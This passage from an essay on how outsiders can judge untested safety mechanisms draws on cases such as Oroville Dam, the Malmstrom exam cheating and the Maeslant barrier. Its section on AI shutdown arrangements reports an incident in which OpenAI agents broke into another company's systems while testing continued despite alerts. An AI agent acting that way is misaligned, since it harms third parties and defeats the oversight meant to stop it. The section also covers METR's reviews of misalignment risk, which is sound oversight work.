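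Medicine provides a rare measurement of this effect, because drug companies had to give the US regulator the results of unpublished trials. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals. The regulator had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look successful, and 3 appeared as failures. Someone who read only the journals would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94 per cent, when the regulator had found 38 in 74, or 51 per cent.

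### When silence is bad news

Sometimes an operator publishes nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a buyer should assume the worst about a seller who could prove the quality of his goods but doesn't.

Suppose many operators each know how reliable their mechanism is, and the reliabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. An operator can publish a verified figure or stay silent, but can't lie. If everyone stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 50 per cent, so every operator above 50 would gain by publishing. After that, the average of those still silent would be 25 per cent, so every operator above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders can take silence to mean that a mechanism is unreliable. The Lisbon audits fit this pattern, since they stayed unpublished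 for a year and contained bad news about the cables of all four lifts.

The argument weakens if publishing is expensive. Suppose the expense is as bad for an operator as losing ten percentage points of reputation for reliability. An operator with reliability t then publishes only if t − 10 is more than t/2, the average reliability of operators at or below t. Only operators above 20 per cent meet that condition, so the mechanisms of those who don't publish average 10 per cent reliability instead of zero.

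A more serious problem for idle mechanisms is that the operator may have no results to publish, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose a share q of operators have never tested, and outsiders can't tell which ones. The untested mechanisms average 50 per cent. An operator who has tested publishes any result above t, the reliability that outsiders assume when they hear nothing. For outsiders to be right on average, t must satisfy

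t = [q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × t × (t/2)] / [q + (1 − q) × t]

The denominator is the share of operators who stay silent, and the numerator is the sum of their reliabilities. t is 41 per cent if half of all operators have never tested, 31 per cent if a fifth haven't, and 18 per cent if only a twentieth haven't. Where tests are rare, an operator with a terrible result can stay silent and pass for one that has never tested. A law requiring every operator to test would therefore make silence count more against an operator, even if publishing the results remained voluntary.

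Some operators have a good reason for secrecy, since a full account of how a missile lock works might help someone defeat it. If the law forbids all publication, outsiders can't infer anything from silence. But if an agency announces its successes and classifies its failures, its silence about a test is evidence that the test failed.

For silence to suggest a bad result, it must also hurt the operator. If the passengers of a city's only funicular assume the worst but ride anyway, the operator has little reason to publish even a good result. Outsiders may also fail to infer a bad result from silence. In a laboratory game that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin described in 2021, one player saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and the other player then guessed it. Silent players mostly had low numbers, but the guesses about those numbers were too high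 on average.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that whatever an operator publishes is true, but an operator's test scores can be misleading. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, had cheated in the monthly exam on launching nuclear missiles. It first said that 34 officers had cheated or had known about it and said nothing. By the end of the month, 92 were under suspicion, nearly half of the base's launch officers. Investigators discovered the cheating from exam answers in text messages, not from the scores, while looking into a separate case of suspected drug possession.

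The pass mark was 90 per cent. According to Deborah Lee James, then secretary of the Air Force, the officers cheated to get 100 per cent rather than just to pass, because commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote.

This made the scores weaker evidence of ability, as a simple example shows. Suppose half of officers are able and half are weak, and that without help able officers get full marks 40 per cent of the time and weak ones 5 per cent. A perfect score then raises the chance that an officer is able from 50 to 89 per cent. If half of each group have the answers in advance, able officers get full marks 70 per cent of the time and weak ones 52.5 per cent, so a perfect score raises that chance only to 57 per cent. Honest officers' scores also become weaker evidence, because nobody reading the results can tell who was honest.

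The Air Force quickly retested launch officers at all three of its missile bases, and about 95 per cent passed. This suggests that most of them knew the procedures, though they knew the retest was coming and had good reason to study for it. An outsider could reasonably conclude from the scandal that the monthly scores had never been much use for telling good crews from bad ones, but not that the crews were incompetent.

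In August 2013, before the scandal, the missile wing at Malmstrom failed a safety and security inspection because of errors during an exercise watched by inspectors from outside the base. It passed a second inspection two months later. The failure was hard to reconcile with the crews' near-perfect exam scores, and the inspection deserved more weight because crews couldn't pass it by texting each other answers, as they could with the exams. After the scandal, the Air Force removed nine commanders at the base and stopped using the exam scores to rank officers.

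### Surprise tests, outside inspectors and published failures

An unannounced test measures the mechanism and its staff as they usually are. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners who expected the testers would surely have caught more. The result is much closer to an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed than a pass in a scheduled test would be, but it isn't one, because the testers may have known the checkpoints' weaknesses better than most attackers would.

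Tests are hard to keep secret. In 2003 guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, did better in mock attacks than a computer simulation had predicted. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that two of them had seen the simulations beforehand, and some guards said that such leaks went back to the 1980s. Surprise tests are also unsuitable for some mechanisms, such as dams, because nobody can stage an unannounced flood.

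Outside inspectors help only if they don't depend on the people they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo and colleagues sent independent teams to repeat the measurements and published the results in 2013. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the independent teams found that 59 per cent did. So the auditors must have passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit, or 88 per cent. That is worse than in the example above, where the operator got a pass published for 70 per cent of unsound mechanisms. If the auditors also passed 95 per cent of the clean plants, a pass would raise the chance that a plant was clean from 50 per cent to only 52 per cent.

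Duflo's team then changed the arrangement for a random half of the factories. A common fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers chose which auditor went where, and other teams rechecked some of the readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. The auditors came from the same firms as before, so the improvement must have come from the new incentives. An outsider who reads an inspector's report should find out who chose the inspector, who paid, and whether anyone repeats the measurements.

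Published failures are also useful because they show whether the operator reports bad news. Diesel generators at American nuclear plants fail to start and carry their load in about one of every 200 tests. An operator with similar generators would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of completing 1,000 tests without a failure. If it reports such a record, either its generators are much better than average or some failures are missing from the report. Five reported failures would be normal for these generators and would make the report easier to trust.

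Operators who expect punishment for each failure will run fewer tests or define failure more narrowly. A partial remedy is to make them list their tests in advance, as many countries now require for drug trials. Anyone can then find missing results by comparing the list with the reports, without access to the equipment. This exposes selective reporting but not falsified results, which someone has to catch by repeating the test.

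For staff and procedures, surprise inspections probably help most, because preparation can change performance so much. For equipment, an inspector whom the operator neither chose nor pays is more useful than surprise, because advance notice doesn't remove rust. Neither helps if everyone examines the wrong part of the mechanism, as happened at Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States.

### Oroville Dam

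Oroville Dam, on the Feather River in northern California, was finished in 1968. It is 235 metres high and belongs to the state's Department of Water Resources. Water normally leaves the full reservoir through a gated service spillway, which leads into a long concrete chute. Beside it is the emergency spillway, a concrete wall about 530 metres long that is lower than the top of the dam. If the lake rises above the wall, water pours over it without anyone opening a gate. Below the wall was an unlined hillside of soil, trees and rock.

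In October 2005, Friends of the River, the Sierra Club and the South Yuba River Citizens League intervened in the renewal of the dam's federal licence. The three environmental groups asked the licensing agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), to make the department cover the hillside with concrete. They argued that in an extreme flood the water would erode the slope and might undermine the wall, which would release the top of the lake uncontrolled towards the towns downstream.

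The department considered the work unnecessary, as did the water agencies that would probably have had to pay for it. In July 2006 a senior FERC engineer agreed with them in an internal memo, and FERC did not order the concrete. The engineer wrote that the spillway met the commission's guidelines, which accept significant damage to an emergency spillway in a rare flood, and that using it at its full capacity of 350,000 cubic feet (about 9,900 cubic metres) a second would not endanger the dam.

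On 7 February 2017, after weeks of heavy rain, part of the service spillway's chute broke up. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) concluded that water had entered through cracks and joints and lifted a section of the slab, which exposed poor rock to the fast-flowing water. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage, and the lake kept rising.

Managers then had to choose between two risks. Releasing more water down the broken chute would damage it further. Debris from the erosion had also partly blocked the river below, and the water backing up behind it threatened to flood the power station. Releasing less would let the lake rise over the emergency spillway. Managers tried to release just enough to prevent that, but at several points they held back even though the danger to the power station was clearly shrinking. According to the Independent Forensic Team, engineers and geologists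 had advised against holding back, having by then recognised how poor the rock was.

Water flowed over the emergency spillway for the first time on the morning of 11 February. The flow peaked at about 12,600 cubic feet a second, less than 4 per cent of the capacity in FERC's memo, but it still cut deep channels in the hillside, which eroded uphill towards the base of the wall. About 32 hours after the overflow began, officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave because they feared the wall would collapse.

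The operators opened the gates of the broken service spillway much further, and by that evening the lake had fallen below the top of the wall. The wall held, the main dam was undamaged, and people could return home two days later. Repairs to both spillways cost about $1.1 billion. They included a layer of concrete over the slope below the wall and a second wall sunk into the ground to stop erosion, much as the three groups had wanted.

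### Why the objectors were right

The emergency spillway went almost half a century without a failure because it was never used in that time. Inspectors visited regularly, but inspecting the wall couldn't show what water would do after passing over it. The three groups asked whether the whole mechanism, including the hillside, was sufficient. They could see that the slope was bare without any secret information, and anyone could work out that a large flow would erode it to some extent.

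How far the slope would erode depended on the rock. FERC's engineer was willing to accept damage to the slope, which made sense only if the erosion would stop before it reached the wall. The Independent Forensic Team found that the poor rock under both spillways was already well documented in geology reports, but that the original designers and builders hadn't dealt with it properly. All later reviews wrongly described the rock as good.

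Together, those reviews probably made the spillway look safer than any single report could have. Suppose a mechanism has an even chance of being sound, and three inspectors each pass 95 per cent of sound mechanisms and 20 per cent of unsound ones. If they reach their conclusions independently, three passes raise the chance that it is sound to 99 per cent. If the second and third copy the first one's description of the rock, the chance is 83 per cent, the same as after one pass. Oroville had a federal regulator, a well-regarded state programme and a series of outside consultants, and none of them corrected the description. An outsider should therefore ask whether each reviewer went back to the original evidence or read the previous review.

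The groups were only partly right. They had warned of an extreme flood, but a modest flow was enough to do the damage. Their request was about the emergency spillway, and the accident began with the service spillway, which was supposed to be the dependable one. They were also campaigning for other changes at the dam, so FERC had some reason to be wary of their motives, though the water agencies on the other side had a clear financial interest.

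Opponents of dams, pipelines and power stations file many objections, and most of the disasters they predict never happen, though people tend to remember the warnings that came true. An objection alone is therefore weak evidence. This one deserved more attention because it described a physical process and depended on a fact that FERC could check, the quality of the rock. A geologist could have read the old reports in a few weeks, for a tiny fraction of the expected repair bill. Even with only a 1 per cent chance that the groups were right, that bill was about $11 million, not counting the danger to people downstream.

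### Shutdown arrangements for AI systems

AI developers have begun to describe how they would stop a model that behaved dangerously. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, but not to test it. The government would verify a shutdown only after ordering one, and non-public information that companies submitted would be exempt from disclosure. Outsiders could learn from the law that a mechanism should exist, but not whether it works.

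In a letter dated 31 August, OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, for now, alerts go to staff, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is a good design because the model no longer keeps running while staff are undecided. But OpenAI withheld the logs of a July incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems. Casar (2026), one of the two members, wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that testing continued both times. This is evidence that alerts did not reliably stop activity under the old procedure, but outsiders have no record of how staff respond under the new one.

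Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, read the internal version of its August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on that document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers state that it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the company also shared extensive additional non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information. An outsider can learn from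 such disclosures whether something important is missing, though she can't check the hidden evidence herself. The low risk estimate is little evidence that a shutdown would work, since risk can be low simply because nobody is likely to need one.

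## Combining the evidence into one estimate

An outsider who has collected comparable cases, test records and inspectors' reports still has to combine them into one estimate. The arithmetic is short, and most mistakes happen earlier, when she decides which step each piece of evidence is about.

### A flood barrier that has never met a storm

A hypothetical barrier at the mouth of a harbour has two steel gates that stand open so that ships can pass. Staff are meant to close them when a storm drives the sea towards the city, but no such storm has come yet. For the barrier to work, the order must come in time, the gates must close, and they must hold against the water.

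The outsider uses the record of comparable barriers to set a prior of Beta(4,1), equivalent to four successes and one failure, for both closing and holding. The mean is 80 per cent for each. Exercises suggest a 90 per cent chance that the order to close will be given. Her estimate before she looks at the barrier's own tests is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58 per cent.

The operator has also closed the gates twelve times in calm water without a failure. This raises the estimate for the closing step to (4 + 12)/(5 + 12), or 94 per cent. It doesn't change the estimate for the holding step, because gates in calm water carry almost no load.

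| Tests passed | Order in time | Closes | Holds | Whole barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| 12 calm closures | 90% | 94% | 80% | 68% |
| 112 calm closures | 90% | 99% | 80% | 71% |
| 12 calm closures and one under load | 90% | 94% | 83% | 71% |

A hundred more calm closures, which would take over eight years at one a month, would raise the estimate about as much as a single closure under load. Calm closures can never raise it above 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, because the closing step was already close to certain and they don't change the probability that the holding step works.

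To decide which test to ask for, the outsider can work out how far each result would move her estimate. Another successful calm closure would raise it by 0.2 percentage points. A closure under load would raise it by 3 points if the gates held and lower it by 11 if they gave way, so she should ask for that test. If the operator offers more calm closures instead, she can reply that the results would be unlikely to change her estimate much.

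The three steps may also affect one another. Bakker (2026) points out that the weather that brings a storm tide may also make a barrier less likely to close. If wind and waves cut the probability of closing to 85 per cent, the overall estimate falls to 61 per cent. The estimate may also be missing a step. According to *Storm surge barrier performance*, a study of Rotterdam, the second most important route to dangerous water levels there is a successful closure during an extreme river flow, because the river fills the basin behind the gates.

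### Changing the prior

The next table repeats the calculation with other priors for closing and holding, leaving the order at 90 per cent.

| Prior mean | Weight in trials | 12 calm closures | 112 calm closures | 12 calm and one under load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| 80% | 5 | 68% | 71% | 71% |
| 80% | 50 | 60% | 68% | 61% |
| 50% (uniform) | 2 | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| 95% | 20 | 83% | 85% | 83% |

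The first three priors have the same mean, but one closure under load raises the estimate by 9 points with the lightest prior and by only half a point with the heaviest. With the heaviest prior, the hundred closures in calm conditions are the better test. The advice to test under load therefore assumes that barriers differ a good deal from one another.

After twelve calm closures, the estimate ranges from 42 to 83 per cent depending on the prior. The choice of prior changes the estimate more than any test in the table does, so an outsider who publishes only the 68 per cent figure is hiding her most important assumption. The estimate also depends on whether staff would order the closure in time. If the chance of that is only 60 per cent, the 68 per cent falls to 45.

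### Errors in combining

Suppose the operator argues that twelve smooth closures prove the barrier is well built, and counts them as evidence that it will hold as well as close. The estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.94 × 0.94, or 80 per cent, but he has counted the same evidence twice, and the closures didn't test whether the barrier would hold. An inspector's favourable report also adds nothing if it is based on the closure log that the outsider has already counted.

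Related tests cause a similar problem. If one crew did all twelve closures in the same calm week, they might provide only as much evidence as two independent trials. The estimate would then be 86 per cent for the closing step and 62 per cent for the whole barrier.

Dependence between the steps does less harm here than dependence between backups. The barrier can't be more reliable than its weakest step, which is 80 per cent reliable, and its chance of failure can't exceed the sum of the steps' failure chances, which is 36 per cent. If the three figures are right, the barrier's reliability is therefore between 64 and 80 per cent, however the steps depend on each other.

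Averaging is the worst of these errors. The three steps average 88 per cent, which is already too high. If an engineer then finds that the hinges are too weak and puts the chance that they hold at 10 per cent, the average is still 65 per cent, while the product is 8 per cent.

### The Maeslant barrier

Two careful estimates of the same mechanism can differ widely, as they did for the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. Its designers had to keep the chance of a failed closure below 1 in 1,000, but a 2003 reassessment put it at about 1 in 10. Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, gives two main reasons for the difference. The designers had used one failure probability for all the software together, while the reviewers estimated one for each task, and even the smallest of these was higher than the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a standard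 of safety management that Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the barrier, had not put in place.

Rijkswaterstaat relaxed the requirement to 1 in 100, after a study found that this would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. It also began formally counting on staff to repair faults during a closure. Its managers still struggle to meet the new limit. The analysis behind the figure has more than 1,200 pages of fault trees, and Mooyaart thinks it may be impossible to adapt.

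In *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, Waasdorp (2025) listed 58 events and conditions that the analysis might have missed or mishandled, and tried to quantify three. Together, those three could raise the failure estimate tenfold or cut it by up to half. He also found that the fault tree gave a 70 per cent chance of failure before analysts added repairs by staff, and 56 per cent when the software for the dock doors was moved up one reliability class. The official figure therefore depends heavily on people making repairs under pressure, and Waasdorp lists the reliability of those repairs as unverified.

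### Structured expert judgement

Where there is no record, analysts ask experts, and experts disagree. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a way to decide how much weight to give each expert. Besides the questions the analyst wants answered, the experts answer *seed questions* from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about one out of 20 true values should fall below her lowest value, nine between her lowest and middle values, nine between her middle and highest values, and one above her highest.

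Her *calibration score* measures how far her results depart from that pattern. With N questions, it starts from

2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where s is the share of true values that fell in each of the four bins and p is the share that should have. The analyst then looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. An expert with two values below her range, two above it and eight in each half scores 0.62. One with five in each bin, whose ranges missed half the answers, scores about 0.00014. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and experts below a cut-off get no weight.

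There is a strong case for checking experts' calibration. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies with 530 experts, and about three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5 per cent level. Whether to use Cooke's weights is less settled. They beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases in an early comparison, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison scored performance with the method's own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had already asked how the method performed on other questions and whether it rewarded experts for reporting their beliefs honestly.

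Cooke and his co-authors answered the first point by using four-fifths of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges. Their average calibration was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54). The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts could get anything from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which questions the analysts used. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams and Wilson, 2020) cites other work in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

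The scoring also treats the seed questions as independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that dependence can make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. For example, when several questions are about the same indicator in neighbouring regions, one surprise pushes many answers into the same bin. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 questions used in each of three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

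For the flood barrier, the seed questions would have to come from ordinary operation, such as how often a pump fails or how long a gate takes to move. Good answers to those are some reason to trust an expert's estimate of whether the gates would close. But the method can't show whether she is any better than her colleagues at judging how the gates would hold in a storm.

### Safety cases and the dispute over numbers

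A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) notes that several safety-critical industries use safety cases. A safety case for the barrier would start with the claim that it can protect the city from a storm of a given size. It would support that claim with a claim for each step, and support each of those with evidence from the exercise reports, the closure log and the structural calculations. A reader could see at once if the operator had used closures in calm weather as evidence that the gates would hold in a storm.

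Some engineers want to assign a probability to every claim in an assurance argument and use these to calculate the confidence in the top claim. In a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of a technique usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to such examples and got implausible answers. In one example, cutting the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 85 to 0.01 per cent lowered the confidence that the system was safe only from 89 to 86 per cent. In another, confidence in two claims, at 95 and 50 per cent, averaged 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95 per cent, raised the average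 to 90.9 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend putting numbers on confidence, but only after reviewers have checked the logic and answered the objections. A claim with very low confidence would fail that check, so it would never reach the averaging step. They call the splitting example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign. They also point out that words can mislead, as when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

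This answers the examples but not the main complaint, which was the lack of evidence that the techniques work in practice. It also means that reviewers have to catch the fatal weakness using their own judgement, not the calculation. Numbers still seem useful for the narrower purpose of finding the claim that contributes most of the doubt. For the barrier, that is the claim that it will hold, but a safety case without numbers might give all three steps equal space.

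### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose the operator now publishes an engineering study that puts the barrier's chance of failure at 1 in 1,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the failure and A means that the argument is sound,

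P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Her probability should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

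The outsider can do the same for the barrier. She gives the operator's study a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, in which case she would return to her earlier estimate, a 32 per cent chance of failure. Her new figure is

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.05 ≈ 0.017

or about 1 in 60. Had the study claimed that failure was impossible, she would still be at 1.6 per cent. To accept a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 overall, she would have to put the chance of a flaw below about 1 in 320.

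Flaws are much more common than that in some kinds of work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and they treat this as a minimum rate of serious errors. About 11 per cent of the statistical results checked in *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* papers contained mistakes, though most came from rounding and copying. The first estimate for the Maeslant barrier was out by a factor of about 100.

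When a study puts the risk near zero, almost any correction for a flaw raises the estimate. A flaw in a middling estimate could just as well mean the true risk is lower, so the outsider's 68 per cent would hardly move. A fair objection is that the answer depends on P(X | not A), which is a guess. Ord and colleagues accept that it is the hardest term to estimate, but they were writing about the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, for which no comparable cases exist. The outsider is better placed because she can use the record of other barriers.

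A second study helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only once in 400 times, and that possibility would add less than 0.1 per cent to the chance of failure. Two studies are not independent if their teams take component failure rates from the same handbook.

### When a real test is worth it

A closure under load costs money, and it could break the barrier. It is worth that only if the result might change what somebody does. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a severe storm in the coming years, that a flood would cost 10 billion euros, and that strengthening the gates so that they would certainly hold costs 250 million. The chance that a storm comes, the gates close in time and then give way is

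0.1 × 0.9 × 0.94 × 0.2 ≈ 0.017

which makes an expected loss of about 170 million euros, so strengthening isn't worthwhile. If the gates held in a test, that decision would stand. If they gave way, the expected loss would rise to about 283 million, and strengthening them would save 33 million on balance. The gates would close and then give way in about 19 per cent of tests, so the test is worth about 6 million euros. With the lightest of the priors above for the holding step, a failure would be much more alarming and the test would be worth about 50 million. Both figures are probably low, because a failed test would also show engineers where the gates are weak, and a repair might cost far less than full strengthening.

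A test closure would also disrupt shipping and could damage the barrier. Mail & Guardian's *Netherlands on full alert as big storm approaches* (2007) reported that Rotterdam expected to suspend shipping for 21 hours for the Maeslant barrier's first storm closure, affecting roughly 60 ships. If a closure damages the barrier, a second storm could arrive before the repair is finished. In *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Maeslant Barrier*, van den Brink and de Goederen (2017) call this risk an important part of the barrier's failure probability. If the invented barrier had a 1 per cent chance of damage in a test, and a severe storm had a 1 per cent chance of coming during the repair, the expected loss would be about 0.7 million euros. By these figures, the test is worth doing as long as the disruption to shipping costs less than about 5 million euros.

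An operator can also test a barrier under load by closing it in storms too weak to require it. From October 1998, a Dutch rule (Staatscourant, 1997) lowered the forecast water level at which the Maeslant barrier had to close from 3.2 to 3 metres. The rule also required a review after May 2003 to weigh flooding outside the dikes against harm to the port. If the barrier had not closed by then, the review would take place after its first closure.

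The barrier first closed for a storm on 8 November 2007, during a surge that Rijkswaterstaat's *Verslag van de stormvloed van 9 november 2007 (SR88)* classes as medium. A computer ran the closure successfully. H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007) reports that almost 20 technical specialists stood by, so the closure is better evidence that the gates work than that the barrier would work with fewer people at hand. A spokesman said that the lower quays in Rotterdam would have flooded without the closure. That loss would have been small compared with a flooded city, so a medium storm is a good time to find out whether a barrier works.
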